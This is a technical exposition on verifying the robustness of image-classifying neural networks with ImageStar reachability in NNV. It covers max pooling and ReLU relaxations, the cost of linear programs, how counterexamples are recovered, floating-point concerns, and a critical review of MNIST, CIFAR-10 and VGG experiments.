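Ti-Lin beats MaxLin in this test, reversing the earlier result, because max pooling usually follows a ReLU layer and the best bound depends on how the verifier handles that layer. MaxLin minimizes the combined volume for the two layers when the verifier uses the single sloping upper line for ReLU. Ti-Lin does better when case splits have made the ReLU exact. The approximate ImageStar method uses the sloping line, so it fits MaxLin's assumption about ReLU better. Any gain for ImageStars may still differ in size, since the tested verifiers keep fewer constraints than ImageStars do.

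### Networks rewritten without max pooling

For tools that have no max pooling rule, a converter can replace each max pooling layer with affine and ReLU layers. The new network computes the same function, but an approximate verifier may give a looser result for it.

Xiao and colleagues compared such a conversion, which turned each 2 × 2 max pooling layer into three affine and three ReLU layers, with Ti-Lin in two verifiers. On one MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.006, the verifier ERAN proved 24.7% of the images robust after the conversion and 69.1% with Ti-Lin. The average time was 645 seconds after the conversion and 18.5 seconds with Ti-Lin. In α,β-CROWN, with changes of up to 0.008, the proportions were closer, at 56.8% after the conversion and 65.4% with Ti-Lin. Xiao and colleagues attribute the conversion's lower proportions to the extra layers, each of which can add approximation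 error.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, report better results with a similar decomposition. Their method takes each pixel value x in the window in turn and replaces the running maximum m with m + ReLU(x − m). It relaxes each ReLU and computes bounds through a dual problem, in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the margin. To save time, it computes the range of x − m from the separate ranges of x and m. This ignores any variables that x and m share, so the method may relax a ReLU whose output is always zero.

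Despite this, CAPM proved 87.5% of the tested images robust to changes of up to 0.0024 on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepPoly proved 25%, and PRIMA, a slower verifier that relaxes groups of neurons together, proved 26%. On the largest MNIST network, CAPM proved 73% and the other two proved 86% each, but CAPM took 338 seconds per image, compared with 1,493 for DeepPoly and 5,560 for PRIMA. These comparisons involve entire verifiers, so they do not isolate the effect of rewriting max pooling. The tests by Xiao and colleagues isolate it more directly, because they compare the rewritten network with Ti-Lin in the same verifier.

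## ReLU layers, pixel bounds and the verdict for a whole network

A ReLU layer leaves a pixel unchanged if it is never negative in the ImageStar, and sets it to zero if it is never positive. Only a pixel that can have either sign causes difficulty. The convolution example produced the images with rows [1 + α, 2] and [−3, 1], where −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. ReLU keeps the 2 and the 1 and turns the −3 into 0. The top-left pixel ranges from −1 to 3, so its output is 0 for α ≤ −1 and 1 + α for α ≥ −1.

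### Splitting at zero

The exact method gives each formula its own ImageStar:

```
                    anchor image   generator image   constraints

first ImageStar        1  2            1  0          -1 ≤ α ≤ 2
                       0  1            0  0

second ImageStar       0  2            0  0          -2 ≤ α ≤ -1
                       0  1            0  0
```

Tran and colleagues' algorithm processes the layer one pixel at a time. At an uncertain pixel, it splits every ImageStar produced so far into two. One gains the constraint that the pixel is at least zero and keeps its anchor and generators unchanged. The other gains the opposite constraint and has that pixel set to zero in its anchor and every generator. In the worst case, a layer with N pixels turns one ImageStar into 2^N, each with the original predicate variables and at most N extra constraints.

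Suppose the convolution has a second filter with the same weights but a bias of −2, so that its top-left output is α instead of 1 + α. Two uncertain pixels allow four combinations, but 1 + α ≤ 0 and α ≥ 0 cannot both hold, so three cases remain:

| Range of α | ReLU(1 + α) | ReLU(α) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 + α | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 + α | α |

The hyperplane argument for max pooling applies here too, with one hyperplane per uncertain pixel. A one-generator ImageStar therefore splits into at most N + 1 cases in one layer. The actual number of cases can be far below the worst case even in deeper networks. In their paper on star sets, Tran and colleagues computed the exact reachable set of a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The set consisted of 421 stars, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

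### Enclosing both cases in a triangle

The approximate method gives each uncertain pixel a new predicate variable β, which stands for the pixel's value after ReLU. If the pixel x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the constraints are

β ≥ 0, β ≥ x and β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For x = 1 + α, l = −1 and u = 3, the upper bound is 3(2 + α)/4 = 1.5 + 0.75α. The new predicate is:

```
   α      β          d

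   1      0    ≤     2       original constraints
  -1      0    ≤     2
   0     -1    ≤     0       β ≥ 0
   1     -1    ≤    -1       β ≥ 1 + α
  -0.75   1    ≤     1.5     β ≤ 1.5 + 0.75α
```

The top-left position now has a 0 in the anchor, a 0 in the generator for α and a 1 in the generator for β. At α = −2 and α = 2, the constraints allow only the true output. The error is largest at α = −1, where ReLU gives 0 but β can be as large as 0.75.

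In the (α, β) plane, the allowed region is a triangle of area 1.5 with corners (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (2, 3). This is the convex hull of the graph, so no single convex set can enclose this pixel's output more tightly. A zonotope has to enclose the graph in a parallelogram of area at least 3. DeepPoly uses the same upper line but keeps only one of the two lower bounds, which gives an area of 2 with β ≥ 1 + α or 6 with β ≥ 0.

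These differences affect what a verifier can prove. Tran and colleagues tested all three relaxations on 17 true properties of the collision-avoidance networks. The verifier proved five properties with zonotopes, six with DeepPoly's relaxation and 14 with the star relaxation. The zonotope method took about a tenth of a second or less per property, while the star method usually took about six seconds. The team says the zonotope method is fast because it uses a simple calculation to find each neuron's range, whereas the other two methods solve linear programs.

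A layer with N pixels adds at most N predicate variables and 3N constraints, and the same limits apply to the total added across a network with N ReLUs. The growth is linear instead of exponential, but the errors can accumulate. The triangle is the best enclosure for one pixel in isolation, but the constraints for different pixels are linked only through shared variables, so together they can allow combinations of outputs that the network cannot produce.

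### From one layer to the whole network

To analyse a network, the program starts with a list containing only the input ImageStar. At each layer, it applies the layer's rule to every ImageStar on the list and passes the list of results to the next layer. Affine layers don't change the list's length. ReLU and max pooling layers can lengthen it in exact analysis, while in approximate analysis the list always contains one ImageStar. After the last layer, the list describes the network's reachable set in exact analysis and encloses it in approximate analysis.

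Exact analysis can process the ImageStars on the list in parallel. The 2020 pseudocode marks the loop over layers as parallel, but each layer depends on the previous layer's output. The earlier algorithm for star sets instead runs the parallel loop over the sets within each layer. On one collision-avoidance network, Tran and colleagues reduced the verification time from 790 seconds on one core to 80 seconds on ten. Using 90 cores reduced it only to 31 seconds.

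A program can also take one set through the remaining layers before it returns to the others. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, compared this depth-first order with a breadth-first order, which is closer to the layer-by-layer method. The depth-first version completed about 120 of 180 checks on collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of ten minutes per check, and the breadth-first version completed about 90. Most of the gain came from networks that violated the property, because the depth-first version could stop as soon as one set reached an unsafe output. When the property was true, both versions had to examine every set and took similar times. The depth-first version also needs less memory to store waiting sets.

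### Why pixel bounds take most of the time

The program must find which pixels can change sign before it can apply either ReLU rule. The approximate rule also needs l and u, which determine the sloping upper bound. Computing each pixel's exact range requires solving two linear programs.

Tran and colleagues illustrate the computation time with a layer of size 224 × 224 × 32 and a solver that takes 0.01 seconds per linear program. The layer has 1,605,632 pixels, and each needs two linear programs, for a total of 3,211,264. Solving them one after another would take 32,113 seconds, or about nine hours. VGG16's first ReLU layer has twice as many pixels, so its linear programs would take about 18 hours.

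In exact analysis, every ImageStar that enters a layer has its own predicate and therefore its own pixel ranges. In approximate analysis there is only one ImageStar, but each layer adds variables and constraints to its linear programs. Tran and colleagues note that solving them takes longer with each layer. Testing the final scores is fast by comparison. In their exact analysis of the collision-avoidance networks, computing the reachable set took 95% of the verification time on average.

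### Solving fewer linear programs

The simplest way to reduce computation, as in max pooling, is to first estimate every pixel's range from the ranges of the predicate variables. If an estimated range lies entirely on one side of zero, the program can apply ReLU without calling the solver. It solves linear programs only for the remaining pixels, and finds that some of these also have a fixed sign.

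In the earlier example, where α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, the pixel −1.5 + α₁ + α₂ has an estimated maximum of 0.5 but a true maximum of −0.5. Solving one linear program gives the true maximum and avoids an unnecessary split, or an unnecessary new variable in the approximate method.

The estimates become looser after relaxed ReLU layers because they ignore the constraints that connect each β to the earlier variables. Zonotopes preserve part of this connection and still need no solver. Bak and colleagues explain that maximizing a linear function over a zonotope takes only a sum, whereas maximizing it over a star set requires a linear program. If the weights of a zonotope lie between −1 and 1, a pixel's maximum is its centre value plus the sum of the absolute values of its generators, and its minimum is the centre value minus that sum.

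For example, suppose the layer after the ReLU subtracts ReLU(α) from ReLU(1 + α). The relaxed ImageStar has the variables β₁ for ReLU(1 + α) and β₂ for ReLU(α), where β₁ ranges from 0 to 3 and β₂ from 0 to 2. A zonotope encloses the same outputs with

ReLU(1 + α) → 1.125 + 0.75α + 0.375η₁,
ReLU(α) → 0.5 + 0.5α + 0.5η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ lie between −1 and 1. The difference is 0.625 + 0.25α + 0.375η₁ − 0.5η₂. The four ways of finding its range give:

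| Method | Range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Exact case splits | 0 to 1 |
| Linear programs on the relaxed ImageStar | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Zonotope | −0.75 to 2 |
| Variable ranges alone | −2 to 3 |

If the next layer had a bias of 0.8, the zonotope would show without the solver that the pixel is always positive, while the variable ranges alone would leave its sign uncertain. With a bias of 0.6, the zonotope's lower bound would be −0.15, and only the linear program would settle the sign. Zonotope pre-filtering calculates the zonotope bounds first and uses linear programs only for the pixels they leave undecided.

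*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* goes further by skipping some of the linear programs for uncertain pixels. The user chooses the percentage to solve, and the program uses estimated ranges for the rest. In NNV, this is controlled by the relaxFactor setting, which ranges from 0 (solve all the linear programs) to 1 (solve none). The result remains sound at every setting, because a triangle built from a wider range still contains the true ReLU outputs.

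The loss of precision depends on which neurons the solver skips. The triangle for a pixel between l and u has an area of −lu/2, so an estimated range of −4 to 4 gives an area of 8, while −0.1 to 4 gives only 0.2. Tightening the first range can therefore remove much more of the excess. But the second pixel may be easier to prove non-negative, since raising its lower bound by 0.1 would remove the need for a new variable. Area also doesn't measure how strongly a pixel affects the final scores, so it is only a rough guide to where a linear program will help most.

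In the relaxed reachability paper's experiments, relaxation significantly reduced verification time for both classifiers and segmentation networks when ReLU layers took up most of the analysis time. Skipping the linear programs for ReLU would help less in a network where max pooling takes up most of that time.

### The order of methods in NNV

No single method is best for every input set, so NNV tries several. For the 2026 competition, its team describes the following sequence in the report by Ladner and colleagues:

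1. Run the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and look for a counterexample.
2. If there is none, try relaxed reachability.
3. If that fails to prove the property, use the tighter approximation with zonotope pre-filtering.
4. If that also fails, use exact analysis where possible, until it reaches a verdict or the time runs out.

For some benchmark networks, the program starts with a tighter approximation or goes straight to exact analysis, depending on factors such as the size of the network and its input.

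This order can skip exact analysis when a sound approximation proves the property, because that proof is just as valid. It also avoids reachability analysis when sampling, the first step, finds a violation. VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*, a guide to NNV, illustrates sampling with 1,000 random inputs. However, a hard instance can use up time in several unsuccessful stages before exact analysis begins.

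For networks too large for these methods, the team also has a statistical method based on conformal prediction, which uses sample runs to estimate a region that contains most outputs. VeriVITAL's *reachOptions Reference* lists defaults of 99% coverage and 99% confidence. A small proportion of inputs can still produce outputs outside the region, so the result does not prove robustness for every image in the set.

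### Comparing the scores

Suppose the last layer gives an output set with anchor c, generators v₁, …, vₘ and predicate P. Write c(i) for entry i of the anchor, and use the same notation for the generators. For a rival class i and the correct class y, the rival's score minus the correct score is

c(i) − c(y) + α₁(v₁(i) − v₁(y)) + … + αₘ(vₘ(i) − vₘ(y)).

One linear program finds the maximum of this expression subject to P. The network is robust if the maximum is negative for every rival class and every output set. With K classes and S output sets, this takes at most S(K − 1) linear programs. For 1,000 classes and one output set, that is at most 999, compared with more than three million for the exact pixel bounds in the earlier estimate.

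Suppose the correct class in the example has the score ReLU(1 + α) + 0.25 and its only rival has the score ReLU(α). The results are:

| Output set | Largest value of rival score minus correct score |
|---|---|
| Exact, −2 ≤ α ≤ −1 | −0.25 |
| Exact, −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 | −0.25 |
| Exact, 0 ≤ α ≤ 2 | −1.25 |
| Relaxed, −2 ≤ α ≤ 2 | 0.25 |

Exact analysis proves that the network is robust on this set. The relaxed method reaches its maximum at α = −1, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.5. But ReLU(−1) is 0, so the network cannot produce those scores. The verifier has to return "unknown", because the linear program alone cannot distinguish such an artificial violation from a real one.

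In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) compare the separate ranges of the scores instead of their difference. They require the lowest score of the correct class to exceed the highest score of every other class. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since in the example the two ranges overlap even though the correct class always has the higher score.

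Wang and colleagues also test robustness against one chosen incorrect label, such as a 60 km/h sign when the correct label is a stop sign. The linear-program method would then need only one comparison per output set, but the proof would rule out only that mistake, not other misclassifications.

### Recovering every counterexample

Now change the correct score to ReLU(1 + α) − 0.5. For α between −2 and −1, the rival leads by 0.5. For α between −1 and 0, its lead is −0.5 − α, which is at least zero when α ≤ −0.5. In the last output set the rival always trails by 0.5. Adding the condition that the rival at least ties therefore leaves the following parts of the three output sets:

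- −2 ≤ α ≤ −1 from the first;
- −1 ≤ α ≤ −0.5 from the second;
- nothing from the third.

The program combines these constraints with the anchor and generator of the input ImageStar to get the corresponding images. The disturbed pixel is 4 + α, so the counterexamples are exactly the images in which that pixel is between 2 and 3.5. The value 3.5 is included because the scores tie there, which violates the strict definition of robustness.

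This works because the exact rules never introduce or rename a predicate variable. They change the images and add constraints, but α₁ in an output set is still the weight of the first input generator. The accumulated constraints of an output set describe precisely the inputs that lead to that case. If the k-th output set has predicate Pₖ, and Qₖ is the condition that at least one rival has a score as high as the correct class, the complete set of counterexamples is the union over k of

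⟨c, V, Pₖ and Qₖ⟩,

where c and V are the original input anchor and generators. With several rivals, the program makes a separate ImageStar for each rival's linear condition and combines them in the union. This is a set of images that a user can sample or inspect, whereas an attack normally returns individual examples.

Tran and colleagues tested this on the network with 421 output stars. They chose a property that the network violated, and 60 of the stars reached the unsafe region. Once the reachable set had been computed, constructing the complete set of counterexamples from those 60 stars took 0.99 seconds. The same reachable set can be used to check several properties, as long as the input set stays the same.

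Tracing the relaxed set back to the inputs in the same way gives −2 ≤ α ≤ 1, because for every α in that range, some allowed values of β₁ and β₂ make the rival class's score at least as high as the correct class's. But the network correctly labels the images with α above −0.5.

The range still contains every real counterexample, so it is a useful place to search for one. Here the rival's largest apparent lead occurs at α = −1, and running the network on that image confirms that the label is wrong. This run refutes robustness, so the verifier can report a counterexample. From the relaxed set alone, it can conclude only "robust" or "unknown".

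### What "exact" means on a computer

Exact analysis is subject to numerical error both from floating-point rounding and from LP solvers, which accept small violations of constraints, up to a tolerance. VeriVITAL lists MATLAB's linprog, GLPK and Gurobi as solvers for NNV. These solvers may return slightly different answers to the same problem, particularly when its constraints are almost incompatible or its maximum is close to zero.

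Such an error may cause the program to wrongly conclude that a pixel is never negative and omit a case, or to wrongly find a small region empty and discard real outputs. In the final comparison, a computed maximum of −10⁻⁹ for the rival's lead would be weak evidence of robustness if the numerical error could be larger than 10⁻⁹. Requiring a wider safety margin would reduce that risk, but it would not restore outputs lost in an earlier layer.

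Some verifiers account for rounding. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's team describes the tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. For a network that will run on a computer, this is a stronger guarantee than exactness in real arithmetic, although a guarantee for one order of operations may not cover another.

The 2026 competition had to decide what to accept as a counterexample under these conditions. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance on the problem's constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the problem. One verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the original limits, and both answers could count as correct.

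Under the new rules, the submitted image must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organizers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the resulting scores violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides another tool's claim of robustness. If they violate it only with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the result cannot count against a tool that claimed robustness.

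Suppose a counterexample requires the rival class to score at least as high as the correct class, but in the reference run it scores 0.00005 lower. The submission would earn full points under the tolerance, while another verifier's proof of robustness could still be accepted. If the rival class scored 0.001 lower, the counterexample would be invalid. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer, as many as it gains from 15 correct ones.

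The strict input rule matters for counterexamples from linear programs because the solver often returns a corner of the allowed region. One or more pixels are then exactly at their limits, and rounding can push them outside. A program can avoid this by choosing a point slightly inside the region, provided the region has an interior and the network still mislabels the image.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding. Fixing the software and its version makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but another implementation of the same network could give a different label to an image very close to the boundary.

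## The first experiments: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and VGG

Tran and colleagues tested ImageStars in 2020 on three digit classifiers, one CIFAR-10 classifier, and the two large photograph classifiers VGG16 and VGG19. They used a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz Intel Core i7 processor and about 63 GB of memory. The VGG results are the best known because few verifiers could handle networks of that size. But those tests used extremely small input sets, so the digit tests better show how the method performs when the changes to an image are visible.

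### Darkened digits

For MNIST, the team trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%. They chose 100 digits that the networks classified correctly and applied the darkening attack described earlier, which reduces each pixel at or above a threshold d to at most δ times its value. At δ = 0.015, a white pixel can take any value from 0 to 3.8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

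They compared the approximate ImageStar method with a zonotope method and a "polytope" method, their name for the approach used in DeepPoly. The zonotope method proved nothing on any of the three networks. These are the results for the other two at d = 240:

| Network | δ | Proved by polytope method | Proved by ImageStar | Polytope time (s) | ImageStar time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.005 | 72 | 73 | 18 | 26 |
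| Small | 0.015 | 65 | 71 | 54 | 119 |
| Medium | 0.005 | 69 | 90 | 302 | 103 |
| Medium | 0.015 | 38 | 88 | 3,148 | 2,462 |
| Large | 0.005 | 81 | 99 | 1,872 | 123 |
| Large | 0.015 | out of memory | 99 | – | 1,523 |

The times are presumably totals for all 100 digits, since the ImageStar method took 0.74 seconds on a single digit in a separate example.

ImageStar proved more digits robust than the polytope method in all 27 combinations of network, threshold and δ. On the small network it was slower every time, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. On the medium network it was faster, but its advantage shrank as the input set grew. At d = 240, it was 2.9 times faster with δ = 0.005 but only 1.3 times faster with δ = 0.015. On the large network the polytope method ran out of memory in four of the nine settings, and ImageStar was on average 16.65 times faster in the other five.

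A larger δ hardly affected how many digits ImageStar could verify but greatly increased the running time. On the medium network at d = 240, tripling δ reduced the number of verified digits only from 90 to 88 but increased the running time 24-fold. The extra time goes into solving linear programs, because a wider input set leaves more pixels uncertain.

Tran and colleagues do not report how many of the unproved digits the networks actually mislabel. The attack turns the brightest parts of a digit almost black, so the networks may really mislabel some of them. On the small network at d = 240 and δ = 0.005, ImageStar left 27 digits unproved and the polytope method left 28. If the network mislabels most of those digits, both methods were close to the best possible result. Running the network on each digit with the attacked pixels set to 0 would have identified some of the mislabeled digits. The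 results show that ImageStar was more precise than the polytope method, but without such a check they do not show how much room for improvement remained.

On the large network, ImageStar proved all 100 digits robust at d = 245 but only 99 at d = 250, although the lower threshold darkens more pixels. The two results are compatible because neither input set contains the other. For example, a pixel with the value 247 must go dark when d is 245 but must stay at 247 when d is 250.

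### How fair were the baselines?

In one example, a handwritten 0 with d = 250 and δ = 0.05, the ImageStar and polytope methods produced score ranges that fit on an axis from −8 to 8, while the plot for the zonotope method needed an axis from −600 to 600. The zonotope method also took 93 seconds, compared with 0.3 for the polytope method and 0.74 for ImageStar. Tran and colleagues attribute both problems to the many new variables the zonotope method introduces, but the result needs a fuller explanation.

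However, people normally choose zonotopes because they are fast. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, the zonotope verifier that the comparison was meant to represent. They report that DeepZ verified 97% of cases on a network with 88,500 hidden units, with changes of up to 0.1 to every input value, in an average of 133 seconds. Some networks are much easier to verify than others, so this figure doesn't predict how DeepZ would have done on the three MNIST classifiers. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a zonotope method that can't prove anything when about 15 pixels vary by a few grey levels.

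This is probably because Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly inside NNV instead of running the original tools. Sharing a code base removes some irrelevant differences, such as the programming language, but it makes the comparison depend on how well one team implemented its competitors' methods. Max pooling is an obvious place where the implementations could differ. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, in which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepPoly, includes a max pooling rule designed specifically for DeepPoly.

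In a fairer test, described in an appendix to the preprint, the team ran the original DeepZ in ERAN, ETH Zurich's verifier for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They chose ERAN's only CIFAR-10 network with max pooling, which has four convolutional layers, two max pooling layers, three fully connected layers and seven ReLU layers. They used the 48 of 100 test images that the network classified correctly.

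This time the attack really did brighten the images. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, any value of at least 1 − δ could rise as far as 1. The results were much closer than on MNIST:

| δ | Proved by ERAN-DeepZ | Proved by ImageStar | ERAN-DeepZ time (s) | ImageStar time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48 | 48 | 115 | 78 |
| 0.008 | 46 | 47 | 122 | 155 |
| 0.010 | 46 | 47 | 123 | 154 |
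| 0.012 | 44 | 46 | 130 | 454 |
| 0.015 | 44 | 46 | 129 | 468 |

At the largest δ, ImageStar proved robustness for two more images than ERAN's DeepZ but took 3.6 times as long. DeepZ's time barely changed with δ because it solves no linear programs. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and say they plan a more relaxed ImageStar method that can also skip linear programs. NNV's relaxed reachability later implemented such a method.

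ERAN needed less than three seconds per photograph here, while NNV's own zonotope code needed 93 seconds for one digit on the small MNIST network. The MNIST result therefore seems to be due more to a poor implementation than to a weakness of zonotopes.

A later comparison was less favourable still. Yang and colleagues, whose team included Tran and Johnson, also ran approximate verifiers in their one-pixel test on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Their exact method established the true answers, so the numbers show how many proofs each approximation missed. With changes of up to 0.01, the network was robust on 78 of the images:

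| Method | Proved robust | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NNV, approximate | 66 | 2,303 |
| DeepZ | 76 | 1,552 |
| DeepPoly | 75 | about 76,000 |
| NNV, exact | 77 | 27,335 |

NNV's approximate method proved ten fewer images robust than DeepZ did, and it took longer. With changes of up to 0.05, the network was robust on 35 images. DeepPoly proved this for five of them, while DeepZ and NNV's approximate method proved it for none.

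The ReLU rule alone can't explain why approximate NNV did worse than DeepZ, because with the same pixel bounds the rule's triangle is never looser than a zonotope's parallelogram. The cause could be the constant upper bound in the max pooling rule or the way NNV computed its pixel bounds, but Yang and colleagues do not investigate it. The 2020 paper's claim that ImageStars are less conservative than zonotopes and polytopes holds for the versions tested there, but not for every network or implementation.

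### VGG and the path of an attack

For the VGG tests, the team needed input sets small enough to analyse but close enough to a wrong label to be interesting. They created these sets using DeepFool, an attack designed to find the smallest change that alters an image's label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the case of a two-class classifier whose score f(x) = w · x + b is affine and whose label depends on the sign of f. The shortest way from an image x to the boundary f = 0 is the step

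−f(x)w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. A neural network is not affine, so DeepFool approximates it by an affine function near the current image, takes the corresponding step, and repeats the process until the label changes. When there are many classes, it computes the distance to each approximate boundary and moves towards the nearest one. The method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, but the changes it finds are usually very small.

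Tran and colleagues ran DeepFool on 20 photographs of bell peppers, using the attack library Foolbox. Each input set is the one-generator ImageStar described earlier,

original + (l + δ) · difference, with 0 ≤ δ ≤ δₘₐₓ,

which covers a piece of length δₘₐₓ, starting at position l, on the path from the original image to the altered one.

The approximate method proved VGG16 robust on 17 of the 20 sets for every combination of l (0.96, 0.97 or 0.98) and δₘₐₓ (10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷). It proved VGG19 robust on all 20 sets when l was 0.96 or 0.97, and on 19 when l was 0.98. The polytope method produced the same counts. Every run took between 314 and 340 seconds except two polytope runs, which took 469 and 885 seconds.

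Such close agreement suggests that little approximation was needed. The two approximations differ only at uncertain ReLUs and pooling windows, and a set with one short generator produces very few of these.

The team also remarks that deep networks may be more robust than shallow ones, based on these results and those for MNIST. The evidence is thin. The MNIST counts depend on both a network's robustness and the verifier's ability to prove it, and the three networks differ in accuracy as well as depth. In the VGG tests, DeepFool attacked each network separately, so 98% of the attack can be a different distance from the photograph for VGG16 than for VGG19.

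### Exact and approximate analysis of one pepper

Next, the team compared the exact and approximate methods on a single bell pepper photograph, at six positions along the path and two values of δₘₐₓ. VGG16 was robust in all 12 tests. The exact method took 64 to 68 seconds and the approximate method 59 to 61. VGG19 took longer and gave more varied results:

| Position l | δₘₐₓ | Exact result | Exact time (s) | Approximate result | Approximate time (s) |
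|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | robust | 234 | robust | 72 |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust | 1,770 | robust | 197 |
| 80% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust | 175 | robust | 201 |
| 97% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | robust | 122 | robust | 107 |
| 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | not robust | 205 | unknown | 107 |
| 98.999% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | not robust | 107 | unknown | 101 |

At the 50% position, doubling the segment's length made the exact analysis 7.6 times slower. The number of ImageStars still stayed modest. In the example where Tran and colleagues plot it against δₘₐₓ, the axis ends at 35.

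At the 80% position, the exact method was slightly faster than the approximation. This can happen because the exact analysis of a one-generator set uses a single predicate variable throughout, so its linear programs are very easy to solve, while the approximation keeps adding variables and constraints. The approximation avoids splits, but this may not save time when there are few of them.

The published paper breaks down the time for one VGG19 run at the 50% position:

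| Layers | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 3.5 |
| 3 fully connected | 2.7 |
| 5 max pooling | 113.9 |
| 18 ReLU | 75.6 |

Max pooling and ReLU took 97% of the total time. The paper's text gives δₘₐₓ = 10⁻⁷ for these times, but they add up to 196 seconds, and the approximate run with that setting took only 72. They match the approximate run at 2 × 10⁻⁷ almost exactly, so the text probably gives the wrong setting. Either way, convolution took a few seconds for the whole network, as expected from the affine rules, and the linear programs took most of the remaining time.

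At 98%, exact analysis found counterexamples where the approximation returned "unknown", but running the network once on any image in the plotted set would have revealed the counterexample shown there. VGG19 labels the bell pepper as a strawberry, with a strawberry score of about 6.2813 and a bell pepper score of about 6.2720, a gap of roughly 0.009. Each score varies by less than a millionth across the set, so the network mislabels every image in it. Current versions of NNV try sample inputs first and would find the error that way.

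VGG19's label changes between 97% and 98% of the way along the final path, about where one would expect if Foolbox scaled the perturbation by a factor similar to the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use. In their experiments, they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across the boundary. If the unscaled perturbation ends on the boundary, the boundary is at 1/1.02, or about 98%, of the final path.

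### How wide is such a set?

The width of the set at each pixel is δₘₐₓ times the difference between the pixel's altered and original values. Tran and colleagues do not give the size of these differences, but other studies of DeepFool provide a reasonable estimate. Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the attack on VGG19 with 16,500 photographs. The Euclidean length of the change averaged about a thousandth of the image's, although it varied by several orders of magnitude. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found average ratios of 0.0019 and 0.0027 for two other photograph classifiers.

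Take a thousandth, and suppose a typical pixel has the value 128 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack then changes a typical pixel by about 0.128, and the width of the larger VGG input sets is

0.128 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁸.

As Szász and colleagues describe, neural networks commonly run in single precision, a number format with a 23-bit significand. For pixel values between 128 and 256, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2⁷ × 2⁻²³ = 2⁻¹⁶ apart, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The input set is therefore about 600 times narrower than this gap.

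This conclusion does not depend much on the estimated size of the attack:

| Difference at the pixel (grey levels) | Width of the set | Single-precision gap divided by width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.128 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 600 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 76 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 |
| 76 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

The attack would have to change a pixel by 76 grey levels, which anyone would notice, to make the set as wide as one gap. Image classifiers often subtract an average colour from the pixels first, which gives smaller, more finely spaced numbers. But even for a value of 32, the gap is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 150 times the estimated width.

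The set contains infinitely many images in real arithmetic, but very few distinct ones in single precision. If all 150,528 input numbers were near 128 and had the estimated width, only about 250 of them would round to a different value anywhere along the segment, each by a single step. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it could not record any of these changes.

The outputs vary just as little. For VGG19 at the 95% position, the bell pepper score varies by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷, near 6.329. That is slightly less than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size. The strawberry score is 0.109 lower, so bell pepper's lead is more than 250,000 times as large as the variation in its score.

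*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that verifiers that ignore rounding can wrongly certify networks as robust, and that an attacker can search for such errors systematically. Rounding is unlikely to have made this particular verdict wrong, because the lead is 0.109. But the rounding error in an ordinary run of the network would be at least comparable to the effect of moving from one end of the input set to the other.

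### What "scales to VGG" meant

The three sets of experiments differ in both the number of changing pixels and the amount of change. The values below are for the largest δ in each experiment, and the VGG width is the estimate above:

| Experiment | Generators | Range of a changed pixel (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 to 25 on average | up to 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | one per nearly saturated colour value | up to 3.8 |
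| VGG16 and VGG19 | 1 | about 0.000000026 |

The method scaled to VGG in the sense that NNV could pass a set through every layer of a network with millions of weights. In the VGG tests, it computed the exact reachable set in minutes, and the affine part of the computation took seconds. Most verifiers of the time could not load such a network.

The VGG experiment did not show that VGG16 or VGG19 is robust around a photograph in the usual sense, where every pixel can change independently by a visible or nearly visible amount. It also did not cover the whole path of a single attack. Covering one path in pieces of length 2 × 10⁻⁷ would require five million input sets, which would take the team's computer about nine and a half years at 60 seconds each.

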